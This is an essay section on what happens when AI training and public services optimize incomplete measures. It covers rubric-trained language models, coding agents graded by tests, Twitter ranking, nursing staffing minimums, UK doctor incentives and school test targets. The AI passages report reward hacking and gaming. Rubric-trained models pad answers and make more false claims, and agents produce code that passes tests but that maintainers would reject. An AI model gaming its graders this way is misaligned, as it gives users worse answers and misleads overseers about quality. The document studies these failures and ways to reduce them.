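Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800 and made more claims, including more false ones. The rubrics gave some weight to factual correctness, but criteria that required the judge to check whether a statement was true carried only 3.6%, which was too little to protect it.

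Length links the listed and unlisted qualities here, as the shared budget does in the city example. A longer answer can cover more points, but it takes more of the reader's attention and gives the model more chances to be wrong. Completeness, the listed quality, improved, and conciseness and accuracy got worse as a result. The safety rating fell only slightly, perhaps because the rubrics often rewarded disclaimers. The share of disclaimer criteria that the model met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

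None of the neglected qualities fell to the bottom of the scale, where the theorem on incomplete proxies predicts they would end up if the optimization were finished. This may be partly because the model trained for only five passes through the data and its answers could not exceed 2,000 tokens. Some links between goods may also have helped, since many criteria required a specific true statement, and an answer that met them had to be accurate at least on that point. The damage was also easy to undo, because engineers can go back to an earlier version of a model.

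The panel's verdict without the rubric deserves some caution. Even without the rubric, the panel's instructions included a short list of the five specific qualities in the table and told it to pay special attention to false claims. They also said that an answer with many items and several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. That rule is reasonable for medical advice, but it favors the original model. Each of the three panel members preferred the original model on 68% to 73% of questions. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against human experts on individual criteria, not on which of two whole answers was better, and they trained each setup only once.

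Replacing the weak judge with a strong one reduced the drop in the overall rating from about 2.3 points to about 1 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Both causes therefore matter, and in science most of the loss occurred only with the weak judge.

A more balanced rubric might reduce the rest. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where penalizing criteria have 22.5% of the weight, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. They describe the smaller drop as consistent with the better balance. But the model had trained on the same unbalanced rubrics, so the difference probably comes from the questions. A proper test would train the model on rubrics with more penalties, which they suggest as a next step.

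### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. The experiments trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and measured their medical answers in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, which resemble the ones used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on physicians' criteria that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training the smaller model on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

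The alternative puts related criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if all of its criteria hold. If $q_i$ is 1 when criterion $i$ holds and 0 otherwise, $I_k$ is the $k$-th group and $W_k$ is its total weight, the reward becomes

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, which the model meets independently with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Under a weighted sum, making any one of them 10 percentage points more likely adds about 3.3% of the group's weight. Under the grouped reward, the same improvement adds 8.1% for the hard criterion and only 1.8% for an easy one, so training favors progress on the criterion the model usually fails.

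This is the closest these experiments come to floors, since a surplus on one criterion can't make up for a shortfall on another in the same group. It still differs from constrained maximization because the group scores are added together, so a model can neglect one group and do well on the rest, and because there is no separate objective to pursue once every group is complete.

| Reward for the smaller model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
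|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| Everything in one rewritten group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The paper's method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a *failure clause*, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit. This recovered a little more, but every version remained well below the original model in appropriateness.

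Strictness doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because partial credit and a single overall score for the checklist both worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. Under all three rewards, no criterion earns a fixed amount by itself. These results support floors only weakly, but they are a good argument against adding up separate targets.

Putting everything into one group also left the model with nothing to learn from in about two thirds of the batches of answers it generated, because every answer in those batches received the same reward. Constrained maximization has a similar problem when no plan meets every floor.

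Before any training, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the rewards changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points but changed the grouped reward by only −0.3. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed the weighted sum by 0.3 and the grouped reward by −1.4, not much more than a harmless rewording did. Grouping could do little to penalize such tests because no criterion prohibited them. Only ProRubric, which includes failure clauses, penalized the needless test heavily, by 5.8 points.

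The paper also tested other explanations for the drop in appropriateness. Making the answers 42% shorter left appropriateness at 27.1, and changing the weights in the sum left it at 25.3. A strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model did restore appropriateness, but only because the model stopped learning. Training a model to imitate example answers from the same collection brought appropriateness to 66.3, higher than the original model's score. The drop therefore came from optimizing the sum, not from the medical material.

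*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the reversal to how the criteria are combined, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to what the rubrics omit. Both explanations are consistent with the results. Grouping the same criteria reduced the loss, but most of it remained. One reason is that answers can still earn credit for extra material across groups. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the original model's.

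The effect varied widely by subject. On a smaller common set of questions, training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The gain in writing shows that a held-out quality can improve when a model optimizes a list. The paper doesn't explain this gain, but presumably the listed and unlisted qualities of good writing support each other.

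The results can also depend heavily on which model judges the answers. When two models compared science answers without a rubric, one chose the original model's answer in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%. Both rated the medical answers worse and the writing better after rubric training. The evidence about medicine is therefore stronger than the evidence about science, though people did not compare the answers in either field.

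### Changing the rubric during training

One response to a model exploiting a rubric's fixed criteria is to vary them during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check the results on separate benchmarks.

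With the full rubric, the stronger judge's score for the largest model's medical answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over the last 200 of 600 steps by 2.0 points in medicine, to 30.1%, and by 7.0 points in science, to 57.4%. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. The researchers had expected results to worsen once too few criteria remained to cover all aspects of quality.

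Rubric Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the ordinary training at its peak of 67.5% would have scored higher than both. Each setting was run only once, so the 2-point gain in medicine could partly be luck. Dropping some criteria during training also doesn't directly reward a quality that no criterion covers.

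Stopping training at the right moment requires knowing when quality has peaked, and checking with the stronger judge costs about twenty times as much as using the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In their four main runs, this difference in likelihood was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's rubric score was highest.

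But the panel's score depends on the rubric, so the signal detects when the judge is misled but not when the rubric lacks a criterion. With the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, so engineers following the signal would have continued. Yet the panel rated this medical model's answers a full point worse when it could not see the rubric.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find the missing criteria before training starts. One model writes an answer that earns full marks but contains a serious defect. A separate judge confirms the defect, and another model revises the rubric to catch it. In one example, the original rubric checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia earns full marks. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. Dantzig did something similar by hand when he read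 each menu and added a cap on whatever looked absurd.

The resulting rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.09% of the time, averaged over nine test sets with ties counted as half. The figure was 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 73.97% for the best competing method. On one benchmark, the number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria rather than more of them. When the attacking model described possible defects without writing out a flawed answer, accuracy was 71.69%. Finding what a rubric omits evidently depends on having an example of what the omission permits, and on a judge that recognizes the example as bad.

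Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three models on 2,000 ordinary user requests. Their repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or formatting. The researchers call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The unrepaired rubrics still improved on the original models in 14 of the 15 comparisons. An incomplete list evidently doesn't always make answers worse, at least over a short training run on everyday requests. This fits Neth's caution that the theorems allow a proxy to do good for a long time before it does harm.

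## AI systems judged by tests and metrics in real use

Programmers already use coding agents, which are language models that edit a project's files and run its programs. Benchmarks usually judge an agent's work by automated tests. Each test is a minimum requirement, and doing well on one can't make up for failing another. Tests rarely check whether the code is readable, well documented and consistent with the rest of the project, so the requirements often leave these qualities out.

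A benchmark that scores agents this way uses the floors-alone design, since it does not rank the changes that pass every test. The code's readability then depends on tendencies the model learned in training.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

An open-source project's *maintainers* decide which proposed changes to merge into its code. METR, a research organization that measures model ability, has twice compared their standard with the tests. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers gave 18 tasks from two large projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The model's code passed the developers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then closely examined 15 of its solutions and found that none was good enough to merge as it stood.

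| Fault | Solutions that failed the tests (11) | Solutions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or substandard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as code that is hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

Faults outside the core function were about as common in solutions that passed the tests as in those that failed. The tests therefore gave little information about other qualities, though four passing solutions are too few for precise comparisons. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing solution ready to merge, about a third of the time the original developer had spent on the whole task. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *METR Research Update* warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for ignoring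 what users wanted, so another model might have done better.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger study, in which four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes) by five models: Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and three versions of Claude Sonnet. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in Python projects. METR did not tell the reviewers which pull requests came from a model.

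The reviewers also saw 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores.

Some of the rejected code was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Other code broke something else in the project or didn't fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed failures they were supposed to catch. The weak judges of rubric-trained models made the same kind of mistake. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models, although it passed the tests about as often as the best of them.

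*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that lists more of what maintainers want. The authors' company, Cognition, sells a coding agent. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote the criteria for 150 tasks and marked some as *blockers*, meaning that they would refuse a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and other solutions score a weighted sum of the criteria they meet. The blockers therefore act as floors, and the weighted sum is the objective. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model on the benchmark at its launch in June 2026, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Solutions can lose points for either wrong code or poor code, so these figures don't measure the gap between the two standards.

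In one FrontierCode task, the agent had to write a new function for printing warnings and use it throughout the project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest through the old channel. The output was identical, but if someone later changed where the new function sends its warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. Tests of the current output cannot measure how easy the code is to change later, which is the unlisted good in this case.

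The newest evidence is more favorable to the agents. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, studied 7,660 successful solutions by 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra. They removed each block of changed code in turn and reran the tests to see whether the solution needed it. On SWE-bench Verified, about 11% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, compared with about 14% of the human developers'. A stricter check that used the developers' changes as the standard reversed the order, so agents and developers probably over-edit at similar rates.

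The agents changed more than twice as many lines as the developers, but 61% of their extra edits added or changed tests and another 13% were documentation. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had often neglected both. The benchmark resets the test files before grading, so new tests earn no credit, yet 81.5% of the agents' solutions edited a test file. The agents' tests caught 68% of the bugs that Goel and colleagues planted in the code. A pass mark doesn't stop a model from providing a good that the mark leaves out, especially if training or instructions encouraged that good separately.

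### A company that counted merged changes

Benchmarks judge one code change at a time, but a company may reward its staff for the number of changes they make. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 before the announcement to 44.3 at the end of the study, or 2.09 times as many. Part of this rise was a company-wide trend, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46.

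The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change didn't rise. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the additional ones included many new features and bug fixes, so developers don't seem to have inflated the count by splitting up their work. If unlisted qualities had collapsed, one might expect some sign of it in these figures.

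But the merge rate depends on how carefully people review the code. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. A steady merge rate with less human review could mean that the code is as good as before or that reviewers notice fewer problems. Merging is a weak signal of quality in open source too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

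Reverts measure quality after the merge, but only when a change is bad enough for someone to undo it. Code that works but is hard to read stays in place. The revert rate also doesn't show the increase in absolute numbers. At April 2026 usage levels, each developer had 1.4 times as many reverts as before, while all pull requests had risen 1.8 times. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. They treat the flat rates as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but they don't rule out a slow one.

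The clearest loss at the company was in human review. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment. Reviewers' time was limited, like the shared budget in the city that had to make cuts, and the target set no minimum for careful review. Automated reviewers may catch many of the same defects, but programmers also learn what is in each other's code by reviewing it.

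### What Twitter users said they wanted

Recommendation systems are a useful comparison because they directly optimize a metric for millions of people. In 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for two minutes. The ranking maximized a proxy and had no minimum thresholds, so it is evidence about incomplete objectives but not about thresholds.

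In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking with 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which list each came from.

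The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological list, and 0.24 more hostility toward the other political side. They also left readers feeling worse about that side. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 lower than the chronological political tweets.

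Optimization therefore did some damage, but only partial damage. In the stylized recommender model, it eventually leaves users worse off than at the start, whereas Twitter's users mildly preferred the optimized list. Engagement and satisfaction apparently go together for most tweets, but not for political ones. However, the audit covered only a single moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

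Milli and colleagues also reordered the collected tweets by what each user said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but mainly by removing tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Stated preferences would be a better objective than engagement in some respects, but they also leave out goods such as hearing from people one disagrees with.

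### Pressure, lack of ability or missing context

The audit compared each person's ranked timeline with the same person's timeline without the ranking, so the researchers could attribute the extra anger to the ranking. METR's studies have no such comparison. A model may write poor documentation because training on tests led it to neglect documentation, because it cannot do better, or because nobody told it the project's standards.

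METR raises the possibility that the pressure comes from training, since developers now often train models on rewards that a program can check. It would have to come from training, because the agents never saw the tests that graded them. The experiments on rubric-trained models do show such an effect, with the trained models scoring below the originals on unlisted qualities. The coding studies show that code that passes tests is often poor, but they don't show that the tests made it worse, because none of them compares a model before and after training on tests.

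Lack of ability doesn't fully explain the unneeded code either. Goel and colleagues asked models to justify every part of their own finished changes and drop whatever they couldn't. The models found 35.5% of the unneeded code, and about two thirds of what they dropped was unneeded, so they could recognize some of it when asked. Models with equal test scores also differ widely in how much unneeded code they leave. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Gemini left 3.6 times as many unneeded blocks per task.

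Missing context probably accounts for some of the gap. METR gave each model a single attempt, without the feedback a human developer would get, and expects better prompting to fix many of the problems. It denies having found a fundamental limit on ability. But in the 2025 study, the projects held all their discussions in public, and METR judged the task descriptions sufficient. FrontierCode includes each project's guidelines in the prompt, and models still fail. The guidelines for the warning task didn't mention multi-line warnings, so the agent had to infer what the maintainer would want, as a new human contributor would.

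One way to decide between these explanations is to track the gap as models improve. If poor quality comes from lack of ability, the gap should narrow. If it comes from pressure, the gap should persist or widen as developers train harder on tests. In METR's data, test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance, but the standard error was 5.5, and the difference became much smaller and statistically insignificant when METR kept only models that had led the field at their release. The blog Entropic Thoughts found that a flat line fits the acceptance rates better than a rising one. *Are LLMs not getting better?* includes the reply that this may reflect METR's choice of models, which were not consistently the companies' flagships. METR's data cover only five models, the latest from 2025, so they can't settle the question.

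The gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate can also be misleading, because it can grow while the quality of passing code stays the same. If maintainers always accept half of the changes that pass, a model that passes 40% of tasks has a gap of 20 points, and one that passes 80% has a gap of 40. The share of passing changes that maintainers accept is a better measure. If that share falls as test scores rise, optimization pressure becomes a more likely explanation.

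Goel and colleagues come close to this measure because they examined only solutions that passed. On SWE-bench Verified, the models' test scores had almost no relation to the share of their code that was needed (a rank correlation of −0.10). On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, the correlation was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to leave a larger share of unneeded code. Adjusting for which tasks each model solved weakened the correlation only slightly, to −0.52. This fits the pressure explanation, but the study compares different companies' models, which differ in much besides how hard their developers trained them on tests.

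Even a clear trend would be ambiguous, because developers can also train models on readability and documentation, and the gap might narrow for that reason. A controlled experiment would train some copies of one model on tests alone and others on tests plus maintainers' judgments. Maintainers would review the passing code at intervals without knowing its source. If quality fell below the starting model's only in the copies trained on tests alone, the pressure to pass tests would be the cause. If quality stayed poor in both groups, lack of ability or context would be more likely, and giving the models the project's guidelines and a round of feedback would help show which.

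## Public services run on minimum standards

Governments have long run rough versions of that experiment on organizations. They set a minimum for one part of the work of a nursing home, clinic or school, and the organization protects its budget or rating while meeting that minimum. New minimums start on known dates and often apply only in some places, so researchers can compare organizations before and after the change, and with organizations it doesn't cover. They can also count things the minimum leaves out, such as cleaners employed or patients who survive. These services affect people's health and education, which are much closer to capabilities than the readability of code is.

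### Rewarding one task out of two

Economists usually analyze such cases with a model from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, in which an employer can measure some of a worker's tasks but not others. One of their examples is a teacher whose pupils take tests of basic skills, while nobody tests their curiosity or creative thinking. She puts effort $t_1$ into tested skills and $t_2$ into untested ones, at a personal cost $C(t_1, t_2)$, and earns a bonus of $\alpha$ for each unit of $t_1$. She raises each kind of effort until one more unit costs her as much as it pays:

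$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial t_1} = \alpha, \qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial t_2} = 0$$

She still does some untested teaching because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy their work up to a point. What the bonus does to that teaching depends on whether extra effort on tested skills makes untested teaching harder or easier for her. An invented cost function shows both cases:

$$C = \tfrac12 t_1^2 + \tfrac12 t_2^2 + k\,t_1 t_2 - m\,(t_1 + t_2)$$

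Here $m$ is her satisfaction from a unit of either kind of teaching. If $k$ is positive, the two tasks compete for her effort. If it is negative, they complement each other, perhaps because pupils who read well ask better questions. With $m$ set so that she starts at 10 units of each, a bonus of 3 has these effects:

| | Tested teaching | Untested teaching |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 10 | 10 |
| Bonus, tasks compete ($k = 0.5$) | 14 | 8 |
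| Bonus, tasks complement each other ($k = -0.5$) | 14 | 12 |

The employer should therefore choose the bonus with the untested task in mind. If the tests measure $t_1$ exactly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus reduces to

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what another unit of each kind of teaching is worth to the employer, $C_{12}$ is the effect of one task on the marginal cost of the other (here $k$), and $C_{22}$ is how fast the marginal cost of untested teaching rises (here 1). If a unit of either kind is worth 6, the best bonus is 3 when the tasks compete and 9 when they complement each other.

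A floor can replace the bonus. If the school requires 14 units of tested teaching, the teacher again does 8 or 12 units of untested teaching, and the shadow price of the requirement is 3, the same as the bonus.

Floors and bonuses have different effects when a teacher has a single pool of time for tested and untested skills and doesn't mind how she divides it. Any bonus for tested skills, however small, then leads her to spend all her time on them. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus. A floor does less harm because it gives her no reason to spend more time on tested skills once she meets it. A teacher who is happy to work 20 hours and must spend 14 of them on tested skills still has 6 for everything else.

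Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, so that rewards for the first cannot distract workers from the second. Nursing homes already do roughly this by giving nurses and cleaners separate jobs, but a single payroll covers both.

### Nursing hours and the rest of the payroll

Most American states require nursing homes to provide a minimum number of nursing hours per resident per day. After a state introduces or raises this minimum, staffing at most homes converges to slightly above it. The small surplus makes sense because homes can't predict who will call in sick. Apart from that surplus, this is the clustering we would expect if the minimum were binding.

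The main study of these side effects, Chen and Grabowski's *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes* (2015), follows individual homes through changes to the minimums in California and Ohio. The changes raised total nursing hours per resident by 5% on average. But the minimums counted a nurse aide's hour the same as a registered nurse's, and many homes came to use fewer registered nurses relative to less-trained staff, according to the trade publication McKnight's. Homes also cut staff who don't provide direct care, since the minimums didn't cover them.

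Bowblis and Hyer (2013), in *Nursing Home Staffing Requirements and Input Substitution*, looked more closely at those other staff, using inspection data from 1999 to 2004 to compare each home with itself as its state's requirements changed. Higher nursing minimums were associated with fewer housekeeping, food service and activities staff. Activities staff organize games, music and outings, so they are a nursing home's closest equivalent to the city's playgrounds.

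A nursing home with fewer cleaners may still keep its rooms as clean, either by cleaning more efficiently or by having aides serve meals and make beds. If aides take over that work, the recorded increase in nursing hours overstates the extra nursing residents get.

Even so, Chen and Grabowski found that inspectors cited homes less often for severe failings and that certain conditions requiring intensive nursing improved. The effect of a minimum depends largely on which staff hours it counts. *Do Minimum Quality Standards Improve Quality?*, which uses national data from 1996 to 2005, estimates that raising the minimum for licensed nurses by half an hour per resident per day improved the quality of care by 25%, mainly because the worst homes caught up. Minimums for direct-care staff in general had no significant effect, possibly because homes found ways around them.

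Nursing homes may not have needed to cut anything to meet staffing minimums. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a 2026 study of nearly 6,900 homes in 22 states, led by its director, Rachel Werner. The study found that minimums raised staffing without causing closures. Labor costs rose by about $273,000 a year, but net patient revenue rose by about $546,000. Werner calls the extra revenue a bit of a mystery and suggests that homes may have taken more patients who bring in higher payments, or that states raised what they pay. If revenue rises enough when a minimum takes effect, a home can pay for more nurses without cutting cleaners. However, the study covers 2010 to 2023, so it can't show that the homes in the earlier studies had money to spare.

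Many nursing homes don't meet the minimum. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that in the last quarter of 2023, over two thirds of New York's homes and most of the homes in Massachusetts had fewer staff than their state required. Studies of staffing laws therefore measure the effect of a poorly enforced minimum. Strict enforcement might improve nursing more but also lead to deeper cuts in other staff.

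### Care that earned doctors no payment

In 2004, the UK began to pay family doctors for meeting quality targets under the Quality and Outcomes Framework. Up to a quarter of a practice's income depended on it. For most targets, a practice earned nothing until it had met the standard for 40% of eligible patients. Payment then rose with the percentage up to a second threshold. This second threshold gave doctors much the same incentive as a floor, because they had a financial reason to reach it and none to go past it.

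The best evidence on neglected care comes from Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*. They followed 653,500 patients at 148 English practices and tracked 42 kinds of care, of which the scheme paid for 23. For each kind, they projected the trend from the three years to March 2003 and compared it with what doctors did once the payments began. The differences are in percentage points:

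| Type of care | First year of payments | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and measurements, paid | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Tests and measurements, unpaid | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Prescribing, paid | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Prescribing, unpaid | −0.9 | −1.7 |

The first-year differences for unpaid care were too small to distinguish from zero. By the third year, unpaid tests were clearly below the projection and unpaid prescribing was slightly below it.

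These are losses relative to a steep upward trend. The share of patients with high blood pressure who had a blood sugar test on record rose from 25% to 46% in the two years before the preparations for the scheme. By the scheme's third year the share was 78%, but the projection was 91%. Growth might have slowed anyway. Doran and colleagues could not check this, because the scheme started everywhere at once and left no practices for comparison. They showed that the first two years of data predicted the third year of data well, but that tests a forecast one year ahead, and the projection for 2006–7 was four years ahead.

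In *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality*, Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme and found that only this study had usable figures on care it didn't pay for. Other evidence points the same way. Patients reported slightly worse continuity of care after the scheme began, and in interview studies many practice staff thought that care outside the scheme and patients' own concerns got less attention. Appointments are short, so a doctor who spends part of one on the items that earn money has less time for whatever the patient came in about.

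Most practices passed the upper payment threshold for most targets in the first year, and after that the improvement leveled off. Doran and colleagues suggest that practices may have relaxed once they could earn nothing more, but also that they may have reached the limit of what was achievable, or that the first-year jump may have been partly better record-keeping. The sharpest bunching was in blood pressure readings, which doctors recorded themselves. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that the readings used for payment clustered at the target and were systematically lower than readings from other times of the year.

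Some care that the scheme didn't pay for improved. The share of patients with osteoarthritis who had a recent record of their weight reached 77%, against a projection of 70%. Weighing someone takes a minute, and a practice that sets up a routine for the patients it is paid to weigh can easily apply it to others. Ho and colleagues found similar "halo effects" for advice on quitting smoking. For the conditions in the scheme, there were also fewer of the hospital admissions that good care from a family doctor can prevent. By the third year these were down 7.7% compared with unrelated admissions, though other policies may have contributed. Deaths from those conditions did not fall faster than the comparison with other countries would predict.

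The scheme later stopped paying for some targets, which took those goods off the list. Ho and colleagues had data from before and after both changes for 14 sets of targets. Quality was a median of 1.4 points above trend three years after payments began, and 3.9 points below trend three years after they ended. Doctors may only have stopped recording care that they still gave. But Ho and colleagues also suggest that payment may have weakened doctors' own motivation, which in the teaching example would mean a lower $m$. If so, listing a good and then removing it can leave it worse off than never listing it, a risk that matters to anyone who plans to revise a list of floors every year.

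### A waiting limit that saved lives

The clearest gain in a good that a minimum standard left out comes from English emergency departments. From 2004, hospitals had to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The rule set no standard for how patients fared afterwards, so a hospital could have met it by discharging them too soon.

The economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye studied the target's effects in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018). A graph of waiting times has a large spike just before four hours, because staff hurried to finish with patients before the deadline. They compared this graph with an estimate of what it would have looked like without the target. The patients affected waited about 20 minutes less. Doctors gave them more intensive treatment and admitted more of them to hospital, sometimes probably just to meet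 the deadline. Mortality among these patients fell by about 14%.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye compared patients who differed in how ill they were and how crowded the hospital was, and concluded that the shorter waits, not the extra admissions, probably saved the lives. Their estimate depends on how well they reconstructed what the graph would have looked like without the target, and it covers only emergency patients. The emergency patients whom hospitals admitted took up beds that people waiting for planned operations might have needed.

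Nursing hours bunched just above their minimum and emergency waits just below their maximum, but the goods these standards left out moved in opposite directions. Bunching alone is therefore poor evidence that a standard harms the goods it leaves out. It occurs when an organization can closely control the measured quantity and gains nothing by exceeding the standard. A hospital can discharge a patient at three hours and fifty minutes, and a doctor can repeat a reading, but a practice can't easily test exactly 90% of its diabetic patients.

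Whether the unlisted goods suffer depends on how they relate to the listed one. Cleaners and activities staff lost out because they shared a payroll with nurses but didn't count toward nursing hours. Emergency patients gained because waiting is dangerous for someone seriously ill, so shortening waits almost inevitably helped them. In Wolff and de-Shalit's terms, prompt treatment is a fertile functioning. Routines that cover both patients who attract payments and those who don't also help protect unlisted goods, as does new money. The family doctors' scheme came with a large rise in income, which may be one reason its side effects were small.

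### Counting the people above a line

The standards so far have applied to a whole organization or to an average, but governments also judge services by how many people clear a threshold. Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, American schools faced sanctions if too few of their pupils scored "proficient" or higher. A school could improve its result by giving a little help to pupils just below that level, but not by giving the same help to pupils far below it or already well above it.

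*Left Behind by Design* (2010), by Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach, tested for this in Chicago. It compared fifth-graders who took the state test in 2002, when the law had just come in, with pupils who had similar earlier scores but took the test before it counted. Pupils in the middle of the range did better than expected in reading and math. The weakest did not improve, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. A 1996 Chicago reform produced the same pattern. It set different standards for different grades, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention to whichever pupils were near the standard.

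The weakest pupils could lose out even in reading, which was on the list, because a school could improve its count without teaching them to read. Subjects without a test lost teaching time. *Choices, Changes, and Challenges* (2007), a survey of school districts by the Center on Education Policy, a research group in Washington, found that 44% had cut time in elementary schools for subjects or activities such as science, social studies, art and recess since the law passed, by about half an hour a day in total. The figures are self-reported and there was no comparison group, but the school day has a fixed length, so extra time for reading and math had to come from something else.

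François Bourguignon and Gary Fields showed in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy* (1990) that when an agency has too little money to end poverty, whom it should help depends on how it measures poverty. Suppose the poverty line is 10, five people fall short of it by 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9, and the agency has 7 to give away.

| What the agency minimizes | Grants, from least poor to poorest | People still below the line |
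|---|---|---|
| Number of people below the line | 1, 2, 4, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Sum of the shortfalls | Any split that lifts nobody past the line | 2 to 5 |
| Sum of the squared shortfalls | 0, 0, 0, 2.5, 4.5 | 5 |

The first rule gives nothing to the two poorest people. It even favors taking 1 from the poorest person and giving it to the least poor, because that lifts the least poor person out of poverty and lowers the count. The third rule spends the whole budget on the two poorest people and leaves the official poverty rate unchanged. All three rules reduce the total shortfall from 23 to 16.

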